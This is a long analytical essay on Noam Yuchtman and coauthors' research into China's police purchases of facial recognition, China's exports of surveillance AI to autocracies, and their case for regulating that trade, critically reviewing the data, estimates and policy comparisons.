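# Noam Yuchtman's case for regulating international trade in surveillance AI

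## Background and the first proposal, 2021 to March 2022

Noam Yuchtman is a political economist at the London School of Economics (LSE). He and three coauthors have argued that governments should regulate international trade in surveillance AI, with rules modeled on those for weapons and other goods whose sale can harm third parties. The argument grew out of research on China, where the police buy large amounts of facial recognition technology. It concerns what happens abroad when an autocracy leads in a technology of political control.

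Yuchtman holds LSE's Hayek chair and previously held the Drummond chair at Oxford, according to the British Academy's *Professor Noam Yuchtman FBA*. His coauthors are Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and David Y. Yang. When Dizikes described their work for MIT's news office in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (2023), Beraja taught economics at MIT, Yang was a professor at Harvard and Kao was a doctoral candidate there. Almost all the relevant texts are joint work, so the views in them belong to all four unless Yuchtman speaks alone.

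In these papers, surveillance AI means facial-recognition technology and the systems built on it, which governments can use to watch people. The same software can recognise a shopper or a protester, so it is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military (or, more broadly, security) uses. Governments often restrict such technologies with export controls, which forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it, depending on the item, the buyer or the use. Economists usually justify interfering with a sale between willing parties by pointing to an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, when a company sells a police force a system for finding demonstrators, the company and the police may both be content with the deal while the demonstrators are harmed by it.

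In *AI-tocracy*, a draft dated August 2021, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) asked whether an autocracy could sustain innovation at all, given that entrepreneurs there risk expropriation and rulers have reason to fear change. They considered other countries only at the end, writing that autocrats elsewhere might import the Chinese technology and that "one naturally worries that AI-tocracy may beget more autocracies". They did not yet propose a trade policy, but their later proposal rests on this paper's domestic findings.

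### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, the transcript of a July 2022 event at the Washington think tank, the New York Times reporter Paul Mozur described how Chinese police use the technology. Police can't watch everyone on camera, so they draw up a blacklist of perhaps 300 people instead of 10,000. It includes thieves, dissidents and petitioners, citizens who take grievances to the authorities in Beijing. Software logs each camera sighting of a listed face and maps the person's movements. It can also alert police, for instance when a petitioner appears near a railway station, and they then try to stop the journey.

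*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the 2021 draft, examined whether the police buy such systems in response to unrest by matching two sets of records by place and date. The first came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports worldwide, and contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second was a Ministry of Finance archive of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The researchers identified 7,837 firms as makers of facial recognition and found 28,023 contracts in which a public security agency bought from them. In one of these, from 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

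Sorting contracts by seller has a drawback because the list of firms includes both camera makers, such as Hikvision, and software specialists. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant on the CSIS panel, said that 8,000 "seems like a lot of companies" for an industry dominated by about eight.

For each prefecture i (an administrative unit below the province) and each quarter t, the authors estimated:

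AI(i, t+1) = β · Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) · X(i) + ε(i, t)

The left side of the equation is police procurement of facial recognition per head in the following quarter. The terms α and γ control for whatever affects all prefectures in a given quarter and whatever stays constant about one prefecture. X holds local characteristics such as GDP, population and government revenue, and ε is the error. The coefficient β shows whether police in a prefecture buy more than usual after more unrest than usual. One standard deviation more unrest is followed by about 0.20 standard deviations more procurement. Purchases are only slightly higher before the unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then decline.

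A fast-changing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget without one causing the other, so Yuchtman and his co-authors also used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can prevent a protest but has no obvious direct effect on what the police order the next quarter. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way raised procurement by just under 0.40 standard deviations, but that figure depends on how the procedure splits the data. Over 100 random splits, the median was 0.241, which is much closer to the plain estimate and probably safer to quote.

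Whether the purchases work is harder to establish. Police buy most where trouble is likeliest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or worse. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same provocation has less effect in a prefecture that already owns more facial recognition:

Unrest(i, t) = β1 · Stock(i, t−1) + β2 · Weather(i, t) + β3 · Weather(i, t) × Stock(i, t−1) + controls

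Weather is weather conducive to unrest, and Stock is the facial recognition that the local police had accumulated by the previous quarter. They found a positive β2 and a negative β3, meaning that such weather increases unrest, but less so where the stock is large. One standard deviation more stock cut the effect of the weather by a quarter (half in the 2021 draft), and one standard deviation more of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined cut it by half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect. Neither did facial recognition held by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply have more technology and less unrest.

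This is good evidence for China, though it falls short of an experiment. The weather was outside anyone's control, but the police chose how much to buy, and those who bought more may have changed other things as well. Yuchtman and his co-authors tested two other possible explanations, past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders, and neither explained the pattern. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after a purchase and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff, which suggests that they were using the systems. Triolo questioned the size of the gain, because China had a capable security apparatus before AI, and he wondered how much of the deterrence came from the mere presence of cameras.

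### What the supplying firms gained

The trade argument also needs a reason why repression at home should make Chinese firms stronger abroad. The proposed explanation is data, and Beraja set out the steps in a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*. Facial-recognition algorithms learn from video of faces from many angles. The police collect such video in bulk and hire firms to analyse it. The firms train their algorithms on the video and can then use the improved algorithms, or the data, in commercial products such as a recognition system for shops.

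Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this in an earlier study by comparing two groups of firms. The first group's initial police contracts came from prefectures with many advanced cameras, and the second group's came from prefectures with few. Both groups gained a government client, but the first gained much more data. Over three years, firms in the first group released about two more new commercial products than firms in the second.

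In *AI-tocracy* the four turned to contracts with a likely political motive, defined as public security contracts in prefectures where unrest in the previous quarter had been above the median. They acknowledge that they inferred the motive from timing. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced around 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of them were commercial. Firms that won contracts had not been pulling ahead before they won them, and firms without contracts did not appear to be harmed.

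The result on exports matters most for trade but rests on the least evidence. The authors found 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. Firms that won politically motivated contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to become exporters afterwards than firms with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest, which the authors describe as a tripling. Yet they also report that only 1% of firms with a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of over three points unless the two figures cover different sets of firms.

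Beraja and colleagues did not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. Their data also do not show whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent and money away from other fields. Yuchtman raised this possibility in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, a 2023 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and added that autocracy can also harm innovation if inventive people leave and foreign investors stay away.

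### The memo of March 2022

The authors took this work to a wider audience in a column and an interview. In *Autocratic AI dystopias*, published on the economics site VoxEU on 17 December, Yuchtman, Kao and colleagues (2021) wrote that the subject had moved from science fiction to "social science fact". Four weeks later, in VoxTalks Economics' *AI: software for autocrats?* (2022), Yuchtman told the interviewer Tim Phillips that the Chinese government's orders were funding innovation in the domestic industry, and that what was good for entrepreneurs might harm political protest.

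Their earliest known proposal on trade followed in March in *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, a short memo for the Brookings Institution (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022). They hypothesised that the Chinese state's demand for facial recognition had made Chinese firms more competitive worldwide, and that these firms' exports would go disproportionately to governments with similar political motives. They gathered announcements of cross-border AI deals and compared them with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and genomics products. The comparison matters because two countries may trade a lot of advanced technology for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

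They reported that China exported substantially more of this AI than other countries did, and that its lead was larger in this AI than in the other goods. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it, a pattern that did not appear in China's other advanced exports. Countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies, bought more of it after unrest at home, with no sign of a rise beforehand.

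On this basis, the authors recommended that policymakers "frame the potential regulation of AI trade" around the rules on weapons and dual-use technologies, and that there be international standards for developing and trading AI. They did not say which rules they had in mind. Their wording would fit a licence for every sale, a ban on certain buyers or something much looser.

The recommendations also apply only "to the extent that" Chinese facial recognition will in fact help governments abroad to suppress unrest. The memo's results cover who buys, from whom and when, but not what happened after delivery. The evidence that the technology works came from Chinese prefectures, which had Chinese cameras and police staff to support it. A buyer without those may get much less for its money. Mozur said of China's exports that he had seen "less facial recognition, more simply cameras", and cameras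 alone made no difference to unrest in the Chinese data. But he also thought a government that has installed cameras and some software can easily keep upgrading them, so a sale that looks harmless may not stay harmless.

Speaking for himself at the same event four months after the memo, Yuchtman was wary of trade restrictions. He said that reading the research as a case for restricting AI trade with China was a "knee-jerk reaction" that "doesn't naturally come out of our work". He reasoned instead from two analogies, child labour and dual-use technology. Child labour is an upstream harm, done in making a product, and he compared it to the extraction of data for training algorithms. He thought international standards, with open markets as the inducement to meet them, were a better answer to child labour than trade restrictions. Dual-use technology can cause downstream harm, done by using the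 product. Governments restrict trade in it, but Yuchtman was unsure how well this had worked, since restrictions can produce black markets. Chinese firms would also respond to a ban, perhaps in ways nobody intended. To change their behaviour he would, "at least in many cases", rely more on inducement than on punishment.

This is consistent with the memo, which did not propose a ban, but it limits what the comparison with weapons can mean. Triolo supported his argument with the case of Megvii, a facial-recognition company. After the United States put Megvii on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to the companies named, the company cut back its work in Xinjiang and moved to appoint an AI ethics board. It then appealed to be taken off the list, but Triolo said removal was politically impossible under the Trump administration. He concluded that a penalty meant to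 change behaviour needs published conditions for lifting it.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Yuchtman disputed that more privacy always means less data to learn from, which would be a drawback of a standard for data collection. "There can be a world with more privacy and more data," he said, but the article does not explain how. He also said that the answer to whether other forms of AI strengthen autocracy in places beyond China's local police prefectures "will need to come from future work".

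## The evidence on who buys and sells surveillance AI, published from January 2023

In January 2023, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) published a Brookings working paper, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, with the data and regressions behind the March 2022 memo's claims about exports. They have since revised it several times. Kao (2025) still listed it as a working paper in November 2025, with an invitation to resubmit it to the American Economic Review. The estimates below come from the April 2025 revision unless another version is named.

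### The database of deals

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the authors looked for public announcements of sales. They began with the bibliography of *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The bibliography has 1,300 citations about surveillance technology bought by governments in 75 countries. A program downloaded each source, and language software picked out the exporting country, the importing country, the company, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked the result. Only 313 of the 1,300 citations described a deal.

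Feldstein had not tried to record every sale, so the researchers searched the websites of all the companies in the report, along with news about them. This gave another 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. To see how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected, and found two deals. That is reassuring about a large American company, but less so about a small one whose announcements had to be machine-translated.

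A report meant to draw attention to surveillance states might also be slanted in its choice of companies. To correct for this, the authors took a list of 2,878 companies from Capital IQ, a financial database, and repeated the search for those that were new. They found 1,636 deals in total between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 and the United States 215. They then limited the analysis to the 100 largest economies, which left 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese and 211 American. The regressions seem to cover more than 100 countries, because the main one has 402,300 observations, exactly what 150 countries with 149 possible partners each and 18 technologies would give.

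The deals cover a range of products, including a Huawei "safe city" system for Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. In 2023 the authors called all of this facial recognition, and by 2025 they called it surveillance AI, though the number of deals had not changed. The later label seems better. They also count sales to private buyers because, they say, many of those buyers resell to governments. As a check, they repeated most of the analysis using only smart-city deals, where governments are the explicit purchasers. China leads there too, with 158 deals to Germany's 124.

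The introduction to the January 2023 paper gives China 201 deals and the United States 128, but the main text gives 250 and 215. WIRED's article on the study, *China Is the World's Biggest Face Recognition Dealer*, reported the lower pair as face recognition and the higher pair as AI in general, but the authors made no such distinction. By July 2023 they had changed the introduction to match the main text, so 250 and 215 are the better totals to quote.

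### China's comparative advantage

As in the memo, the authors compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, which they call frontier technologies. They took ten fields from a list by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and matched them to 16 categories in UN trade data. The match is loose, since the fields include robotics, drones and genomics, while steam turbines and radioactive materials are among the categories.

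For each exporter i, importer j and technology s, they estimated:

Trade(i, j, s) = β0 + β1 · China(i) + β2 · AI(s) + β3 · China(i) × AI(s) + controls(i, j) + ε(i, j, s)

Trade is 1 if the two countries have any recorded trade in that technology and 0 if they have none. China is 1 when the exporter is China, and AI is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them. The coefficient of interest, β3, is a difference of differences:

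β3 = (China's AI links − China's other frontier links) − (other exporters' AI links − their other frontier links)

Each term is the share of possible partners to which the exporter sells. Customs offices routinely record shipments, but a surveillance deal enters the database only if somebody announces it. AI links will therefore look rare for every exporter compared with trade recorded by customs. Subtracting the second bracket removes this gap as long as it is about the same for all exporters.

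The estimate of β3 is 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. For exporters other than China, links in surveillance AI were 35.6 percentage points less common than links in other frontier technologies. For China, the same regression shows they were 11.8 points more common. The difference between those two figures is 47.4 points, which the authors mistakenly describe as the gap between China's AI exports and its other frontier exports. Adding controls for trade agreements, language, religion and geography barely changes the result.

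Beraja and colleagues then repeated the estimate with each other exporter in China's place. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind. China also had an advantage in steam turbines, radioactive materials and laser processes, but a much smaller one.

In January 2023, Yuchtman and his co-authors reported that China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and the United States to 48, which they described as "roughly twice as many". From July 2023 they gave the US figure as 57 but kept the description, although the ratio had fallen to just under one and a half.

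### The lean towards autocracies

To measure autocratic bias, the authors looked at one exporter at a time and changed what they compared:

Bias = (AI links with autocracies and weak democracies − other frontier links with them) − (AI links with mature democracies − other frontier links with them)

China's estimated bias is 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103. The estimate for the United States is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, so there is no sign of bias in either direction. No other exporter has a larger bias than China, and surveillance AI is the only one of the frontier technologies in which China shows a bias.

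The January 2023 paper describes the Chinese figure as an increase of 0.22 standard deviations, and later versions describe it as a 22% increase in probability. Since the outcome is either 1 or 0, the figure is best read as 22 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. The evidence for a difference between China and the United States is stronger. When the authors put both exporters into one regression, China's bias exceeded the American one by 0.324, with a standard error of 0.103.

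Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18.2 purchases of surveillance AI from all sellers, and the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China than mature democracies did, averaging 2.2 purchases to 1.6, but less from the United States, averaging 0.8 to 2.4. The Chinese averages imply that about 60% of China's deals went to autocracies and weak democracies, but Beraja and colleagues put the share at 44% in the September 2023 version of their paper.

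The bias regression is more puzzling. It puts China's AI links with mature democracies 60 points below its other frontier links with them, and its AI links with autocracies and weak democracies about 38 points below. Yet the regression for comparative advantage puts China's AI links 11.8 points above its other frontier links. The equations as printed could hardly produce both results from the same data. Perhaps the regressions adjust for trading partners' size in different ways. Until this is resolved, I would not rely on the exact figure of 47.4 points. The ranking of exporters and the count of 83 countries against 57 are safer to cite.

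The smart-city results also changed between versions. In January 2023, China's bias in those deals was 0.180, with a standard error of 0.111, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By April 2025 it was 0.243, with a standard error of 0.106. The American figure moved from −0.256, a clear lean towards mature democracies, to 0.023.

### Purchases in years of unrest

A lean towards autocracies could have innocent causes, such as price. The authors therefore asked whether these governments buy when they have most reason to want political control. For each importing country j and year t, they estimated:

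Import(j, t) = Σ β(h) · Unrest(j, h) + α(t) + γ(j) + ε(j, t), with h running from t − 2 to t + 2

Import is 1 if the country made any surveillance AI deal with China that year. The sum covers unrest in the same year, the two years before and the two years after, with one of the five years left out as the baseline. α and γ have the same purpose as in the Chinese study, but here they are for years and countries.

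In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal with China in the same year by 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the controls. The standard errors range from 4.1 to 4.8 points, and the lowest estimate, which has the fewest controls, is significant only at the 10% level. The effect is large relative to the average for this group, which was about one deal per country every six years. Purchases were no higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. In mature democracies, the same-year estimates were negative, between −5.5 and −7.4 points, but none differed reliably from zero.

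Yuchtman and his co-authors take the lack of an earlier rise as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for Chinese prefectures, where they had quarterly data and could use the weather to predict unrest. Annual data can't show whether the protest or the contract came first within a year. The measure of unrest is also very broad, because it draws on 18.4 million events from GDELT, the news database used in the Chinese study, and counts sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval along with protests and violence.

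It is also unclear whether the pattern is specific to Chinese technology. Beraja and colleagues report no such response in purchases from the United States, but their estimates for those purchases range from 0.110 to 0.236, with standard errors of about 0.14 to 0.15, which is too imprecise to establish an effect or rule one out.

### Other explanations the authors tested

American companies might keep quiet about sales to unpopular regimes, which would make China look more biased by comparison. The researchers point out that companies do announce such deals, and reproduce an American press release about Kuwait and a Chinese one about Saudi Arabia. When they dropped all American exports and estimated China's comparative advantage again, it rose slightly, to 0.494. This addresses the concern about China's lead over the rest of the world, but not about the direct comparison with the United States.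 If American companies do hide sales to autocracies, the true American bias is higher than −0.015, though China's own figure of 0.222 would be unaffected.

Chinese aid doesn't seem to explain the autocratic bias, although a country with Chinese-built infrastructure may find Chinese surveillance systems easier to install. When the authors allowed AI purchases to vary with aid received, the bias barely changed, at 0.218, and aid made no detectable difference. Three narrower definitions of aid gave estimates of the bias between 0.197 and 0.231. In the September 2023 version, they added that voting with China at the United Nations didn't account for the bias either.

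Another possible explanation, that buyers turned to China because American companies refused to serve them, does not appear to fit the data. Of the 23 American companies in the database, three had announced restrictions: IBM by type of regime, Microsoft for police departments and Google for all governments. Microsoft was the first, in 2018. When the authors used only earlier deals, which left less than half of the sample, they found a Chinese bias of 0.166, with a standard error of 0.099. The American estimate was −0.230, so American exports leaned more towards mature democracies before the bans than over the whole period. If the bans had driven the pattern, that lean should have been weaker before them.

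The Chinese half of this test needs checking, though. All four columns of its estimates match, to the last digit, those from a separate test that used only the deals in Carnegie's bibliography. The duplication goes back to January 2023. One set was probably copied by mistake, but it isn't clear which.

### What the data leave open

The authors acknowledge that they cannot test whether the Chinese government subsidises sales to autocracies as part of its foreign policy. The aid figures don't settle the question, since a subsidy could reach the exporter through cheap credit or tax relief at home. The question matters for regulation because a seller with state backing could respond to a new restriction by cutting its prices.

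The tests don't rule out a more ordinary explanation, that some of the autocratic bias may come from poorer buyers preferring cheaper products. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, and the regressions control for a country's total GDP, but the listed controls don't include income per head. Beraja and colleagues reran the bias regression with 167 other national characteristics in place of regime type, one at a time, and regime type had one of the largest positive effects. But countries with above-median national income per head were 24.2 points less likely to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other frontier goods, a slightly bigger gap than for regime type. Because the regressions tested income and regime type separately, they can't show how much of the bias is due to income.

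In January 2023 the authors also stressed that autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own bought more from China. That result looks fragile, because with purchases measured in standard deviations, the estimate was −0.329 for the whole database but only −0.013, and no longer significant, for the Carnegie deals. By 2025 they had moved the finding to a footnote.

The database provides little information about the size of the trade. The authors know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Among these, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for the rest. A camera system for one building can therefore count the same as a network for a capital city.

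The evidence on who buys and sells surveillance AI also doesn't show how buyers use it. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a separate study, examined whether technology transfers from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei helped governments expand digital surveillance, filter or shut down the internet, and target people for what they posted. The effect depended on the recipient country's existing political institutions.

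## The case for regulating the trade, 2023 to 2025

Yuchtman and his co-authors base their case for regulation on harm to people who take no part in the sale, chiefly citizens of the buying country. They first made this case in full in the January 2023 working paper that reported the trade data. They have since changed its emphasis but not its substance.

### How the wording changed

The March 2022 memo compared surveillance AI with weapons and dual-use technologies. In January 2023, Beraja and colleagues wrote that governments should model AI trade rules on those for "products with global externalities", and described the harm as lost civil liberties and political rights. Their comparison still included dual-use technology, but it left out weapons and added child labour and pollution.

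The January 2023 abstract ended with that recommendation. By July, Beraja and colleagues had replaced it with a sentence questioning whether economic integration spreads liberal institutions, and they made the policy argument only in the paper's last paragraph. They seem to have been presenting the work more as a finding about trade than as a proposal for law.

On 24 July 2024 Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, with a contribution from Kao, published a column for a general audience on the opinion site Project Syndicate, titled *China Is Exporting Its AI Surveillance State*. They wrote that their findings suggest "a need for tighter AI trade regulation". This was firmer than their position in the working papers, where they had discussed what such regulation could be modelled on without saying that there should be more of it.

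The April 2025 revision repeats the 2023 paragraph almost word for word, but replaces "facial recognition AI" with "surveillance AI" and adds a passage on geopolitics. The authors don't name an export control, a licensing rule or a regulator in any of these texts. They also don't say whether the rules should bind the seller's government, the buyer's government or the company. The three comparisons are the best guide to what they have in mind.

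### Three models for a rule

Yuchtman and his coauthors note that surveillance AI can do both upstream and downstream harm, but they don't match each comparison to a particular rule. The matches below are inferences from how governments usually treat such goods.

Beraja and colleagues include dual-use technology as a model for downstream harm because such goods can contribute to global conflict. Sales usually require a licence, which an official can refuse after reviewing the buyer and the stated use. Licensing suits products whose harm depends on the user, but the buyer can change the use after delivery, perhaps just by loading a different list of faces. In the 2024 column, the authors also used the comparison to point out that facial recognition, like other dual-use technologies, can benefit consumers and firms, so rules need careful design.

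Yuchtman and his coauthors compare upstream harm, which occurs in making a product, to child labour. Here the harmful input is data that police gathered for repression. The corresponding rule would set a standard for how companies obtain training data, and importing countries would reject products that fail it. An inspector can visit a factory, but would find it much harder to tell from a finished algorithm whose faces were used to train it. The economics also differ, because making more carpets with child labour requires more of that labour, whereas a company can sell another copy of trained software without any more police video. Foreign sales therefore add to the upstream harm only if the prospect of them leads to more data collection, and Yuchtman and his coauthors haven't tested whether it does.

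An import standard would also depend on the importers. Autocracies that want the product have little reason to ask where its data came from. Mature democracies have some leverage because, according to the column by Beraja and colleagues, China sells roughly as much to them as to the other group.

Pollution is the broadest comparison. The working papers use it to illustrate harm from either production or use, and the column uses it to illustrate the downstream loss of liberties. Economists would typically tax polluters by the amount of damage they do or cap total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so one tax rate can apply to everyone. The harm from surveillance AI depends on who buys it, and in a well-governed country it could even benefit bystanders by reducing crime. A tax would therefore have to vary with the buyer, which would make it something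 like a licence.

Pollution crosses borders, while repression mainly harms the buyer's own citizens. Those citizens are not party to the sale, so the harm is still an externality, but calling it "global" is harder to justify. Economists would normally leave a harm inside one country to that country's government. Here the government is the buyer and may want the repression, so other countries can't rely on it to correct the problem. That is a good reason for them to act, though the reason concerns human rights more than spillovers between countries, and the buyer will probably call such action interference.

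Yuchtman and his coauthors suggest that the trade could also harm countries that don't import the technology, though they haven't measured this harm. Imported surveillance technology may strengthen autocrats and push weak democracies towards autocracy, and more autocracies could be bad for other countries.

### Why countries would have to enforce the rules together

An invented example shows how a sale that both parties want can cause a net loss, and how a ban can make the loss bigger. Suppose a company can make a surveillance system for 20. A government values it at 30, and the system does 15 of harm to citizens. At any price between 20 and 30, buyer and seller both gain, and their combined gain is 10. With the harm to citizens included, the total is negative:

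30 − 20 − 15 = −5

A ban that stops the sale altogether avoids this loss. But suppose the ban binds only that seller, and a rival in another country can supply the same system at a cost of 22. The government still gets its system, citizens suffer the same harm, and production uses up 2 more:

30 − 22 − 15 = −7

The country that imposed the ban has given up its profit without protecting anyone. The rival can now charge almost 30 and earn up to 8, so its government has a motive to stay out of any agreement, or to sign one and not enforce it. This is probably why Beraja and colleagues want regulation to ensure "countries' ability to credibly commit to enforcing such regulations", though they don't explain the phrase or offer a model of their own.

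A ban by one country can help if the alternatives are worse or too expensive. If the rival's system were worse at finding protesters, it might be worth only 26 to the government and do 8 of harm. The total would then be 26 − 22 − 8 = −4, a slightly smaller loss than with no ban. If no rival could supply the system for less than 30, the ban would work without other countries joining it. Some readers will object to counting the 30 as a benefit, since the government wants the system in order to stay in power. Leaving it out makes every sale look worse, but replacing the first seller with an equally capable rival still adds 2 to the loss.

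China matters most to such an agreement because it is the largest exporter. If China did not join, restrictions elsewhere could send buyers to Chinese companies. The research also found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more in years of unrest, so the temptation to break the agreement would be greatest when the technology was most likely to be used for repression.

In the 2025 revision, Beraja and colleagues wrote that geopolitics "will surely shape trade regulation", for surveillance AI and more generally, but they did not elaborate. Rivalry with China may give the United States a reason to restrict Chinese sales, but it may also make it harder for either country to trust the other's enforcement. It may also produce rules that restrict a rival's companies but not domestic companies making similar sales.

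### Elections in the buying countries

The January 2023 paper had no results on later political change in the buying countries. Beraja and colleagues added some in July 2023. They combined 27 questions from NELDA, Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov's dataset on national elections, into an index of institutional quality. The questions cover, for instance, whether the opposition could run, whether the media favoured the incumbent, whether civilians died in election violence and whether monitors were present. Countries that hold no elections receive the lowest score.

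For each buying country j, they estimated:

Change in institutions(j) = β0 + β1 · Imports during unrest(j) + ε(j)

The left side is the change in the index from 2005–2007 to the end of the period. Imports during unrest are the country's surveillance AI deals with China in years of high unrest, measured in standard deviations. A negative β1 means institutions declined more in countries that made more of these deals. The paper also reports the same regression for mature democracies and, separately, for purchases from the United States.

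| Buyers and seller | Countries | Estimate without controls | Standard error | Estimates with controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autocracies and weak democracies buying from China | 46 | −0.556 | 0.209 | −0.704 to −0.526 |
| Mature democracies buying from China | 45 | 0.091 | 0.026 | −0.157 to 0.289 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies buying from the US | 46 | −0.671 | 0.360 | −0.680 to −0.540 |

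The first estimate, a fall of 0.556 on the index, is about four-fifths of the gap between the average autocracy or weak democracy (−0.4) and the average mature democracy (0.3). It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.97 to −0.15. The estimated decline is smaller for smart-city deals alone. Purchases in a year of high unrest are also negatively associated with the change in institutions over the following two years.

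Riots and protests after an election lower the index, so unrest can reduce a country's score even if its electoral rules stay the same. Controlling for total unrest gave an estimate of −0.687, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the result. One question appears to be scored backwards, because a country loses points if reports critical of how the government handled the election reached large numbers of people. The main text and the note under the results define high unrest differently (above the median in one, more than one standard deviation above the mean in the other) and end the period in different years. The discrepancy was still there in April 2025.

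The column reports no association between imports and institutional quality in mature democracies. That is a fair reading of the estimates with controls, none of which differs reliably from zero, but the estimate without controls is positive and statistically significant. Neither result shows the decline seen among the other buyers. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* reports a similar finding for Huawei's transfers.

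The American estimate is at least as negative as the Chinese one, though too imprecise to be significant at the 5% level. Beraja and colleagues infer that regimes seeking more control can buy from several countries, even if they mostly turn to China. This is a reason for regulators to consider the buyer and the use as well as the seller's nationality, since a rule against Chinese systems alone would not restrict American sales to the same governments.

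### Arms purchases and transitions to democracy

The authors later repeated their analysis of unrest with Chinese arms in place of Chinese surveillance AI and found a similar pattern, with autocracies and weak democracies importing more in years of unrest. They also found that Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not change with unrest, so a general increase in Chinese business with troubled countries seems an unlikely explanation for the purchases of cameras and weapons. The arms result gives some support to the comparison with weapons that the authors had made in the 2022 memo but had dropped by then.

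Beraja and colleagues also counted how many autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. Only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest did so, compared with 5 of the 23 with below-median imports. They acknowledge that the sample is small and say only that the tactics used during unrest, taken together, "may indeed entrench non-democratic regimes".

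The split could also be due to chance. If imports had no connection with democratisation, a split at least this uneven would still arise about 19% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The comparison also doesn't control for other differences between governments. Those that buy a lot of surveillance technology may be richer or more firmly in power to begin with, which would make them less likely to fall regardless of what they bought.

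### Why the authors call these joint outcomes

Beraja and colleagues did not explicitly warn against reading the decline in institutions as an effect of the purchases when they first reported it in July 2023. They had added that warning by the 2024 column, where they wrote that they saw the imports and the decline as "the joint outcome of a regime's pursuit of greater political control". A ruler who faces protests may buy cameras, import weapons and bar opposition candidates, all for the same reason. Purchases and worse elections would then occur together even if the cameras had no effect. Project Syndicate, in its summary of the column, nevertheless attributed to them the causal conclusion that Chinese exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

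This caveat weakens the case for regulation because only harm that the sale causes counts as an externality. In the invented example, the sale is harmful overall only if the system does more than 10 of damage. Suppose citizens lose 15, but would have lost 11 anyway because the ruler would have jailed opponents with or without cameras. The sale then causes only 4 of harm, and the sum becomes 30 − 20 − 4 = 6, a net gain on these terms. Preventing the sale would no longer pass the economic test, even though the government is just as repressive.

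Yuchtman and his co-authors have no test for buyers abroad comparable to their weather-based test in Chinese prefectures. Their findings on elections can still help an official deciding on a licence to judge which customers are likely to misuse a system. A purchase by an autocracy during a wave of protests is a reasonable warning sign, even if it doesn't cause what follows. The official would also want to know whether refusing the sale would change anything, which can't be determined from these data.

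### The challenge to the belief that trade spreads democracy

Many Western politicians held that trade with democracies makes other countries more democratic. The column opens with George H. W. Bush's remark that no nation has found a way to import the world's goods "while stopping foreign ideas at the border". In the longer paper, Beraja and colleagues also quote Bill Clinton, who argued in 2000 that joining the World Trade Organization would move China in the right direction, though not overnight.

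Yuchtman and his co-authors think the belief relied on conditions that no longer always hold. Mature democracies used to lead in inventing and exporting frontier technology, which did not particularly favour autocrats. China now leads in exporting a technology that does favour them. They conclude that the political effect of trade is ambiguous and depends on who has the comparative advantage, who buys and in what circumstances.

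Economists who study institutions and trade have mostly looked at how secure property rights, enforceable contracts and the rule of law help countries export. Beraja and colleagues instead attribute China's advantage in surveillance AI to autocracy itself, because state surveillance provides useful data. If they are right, open markets could reward repression at home as well as supply tools for it abroad. This claim depends on the link between police contracts and exports, for which their evidence is thin.

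The historical part of the argument is also less well supported than it sounds. Yuchtman and his co-authors assert that earlier frontier technologies did not favour autocrats, but they don't test the claim. In their own footnote on technologies with political effects, they cite a study of propaganda and the Rwandan genocide as an example for radio.

In the column they go further and suggest that China's greater integration with the developing world may do "precisely the opposite" of spreading democracy. Their data can't support so broad a claim, because they studied one product and did not estimate how trade with China as a whole affects political institutions. Cheap phones and solar panels might have different effects from police cameras. If surveillance AI is the exception, the remedy is a narrow rule on that product and its riskiest buyers that leaves the rest of the trade open.

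## Existing controls, objections and replies, 2019 to 2026

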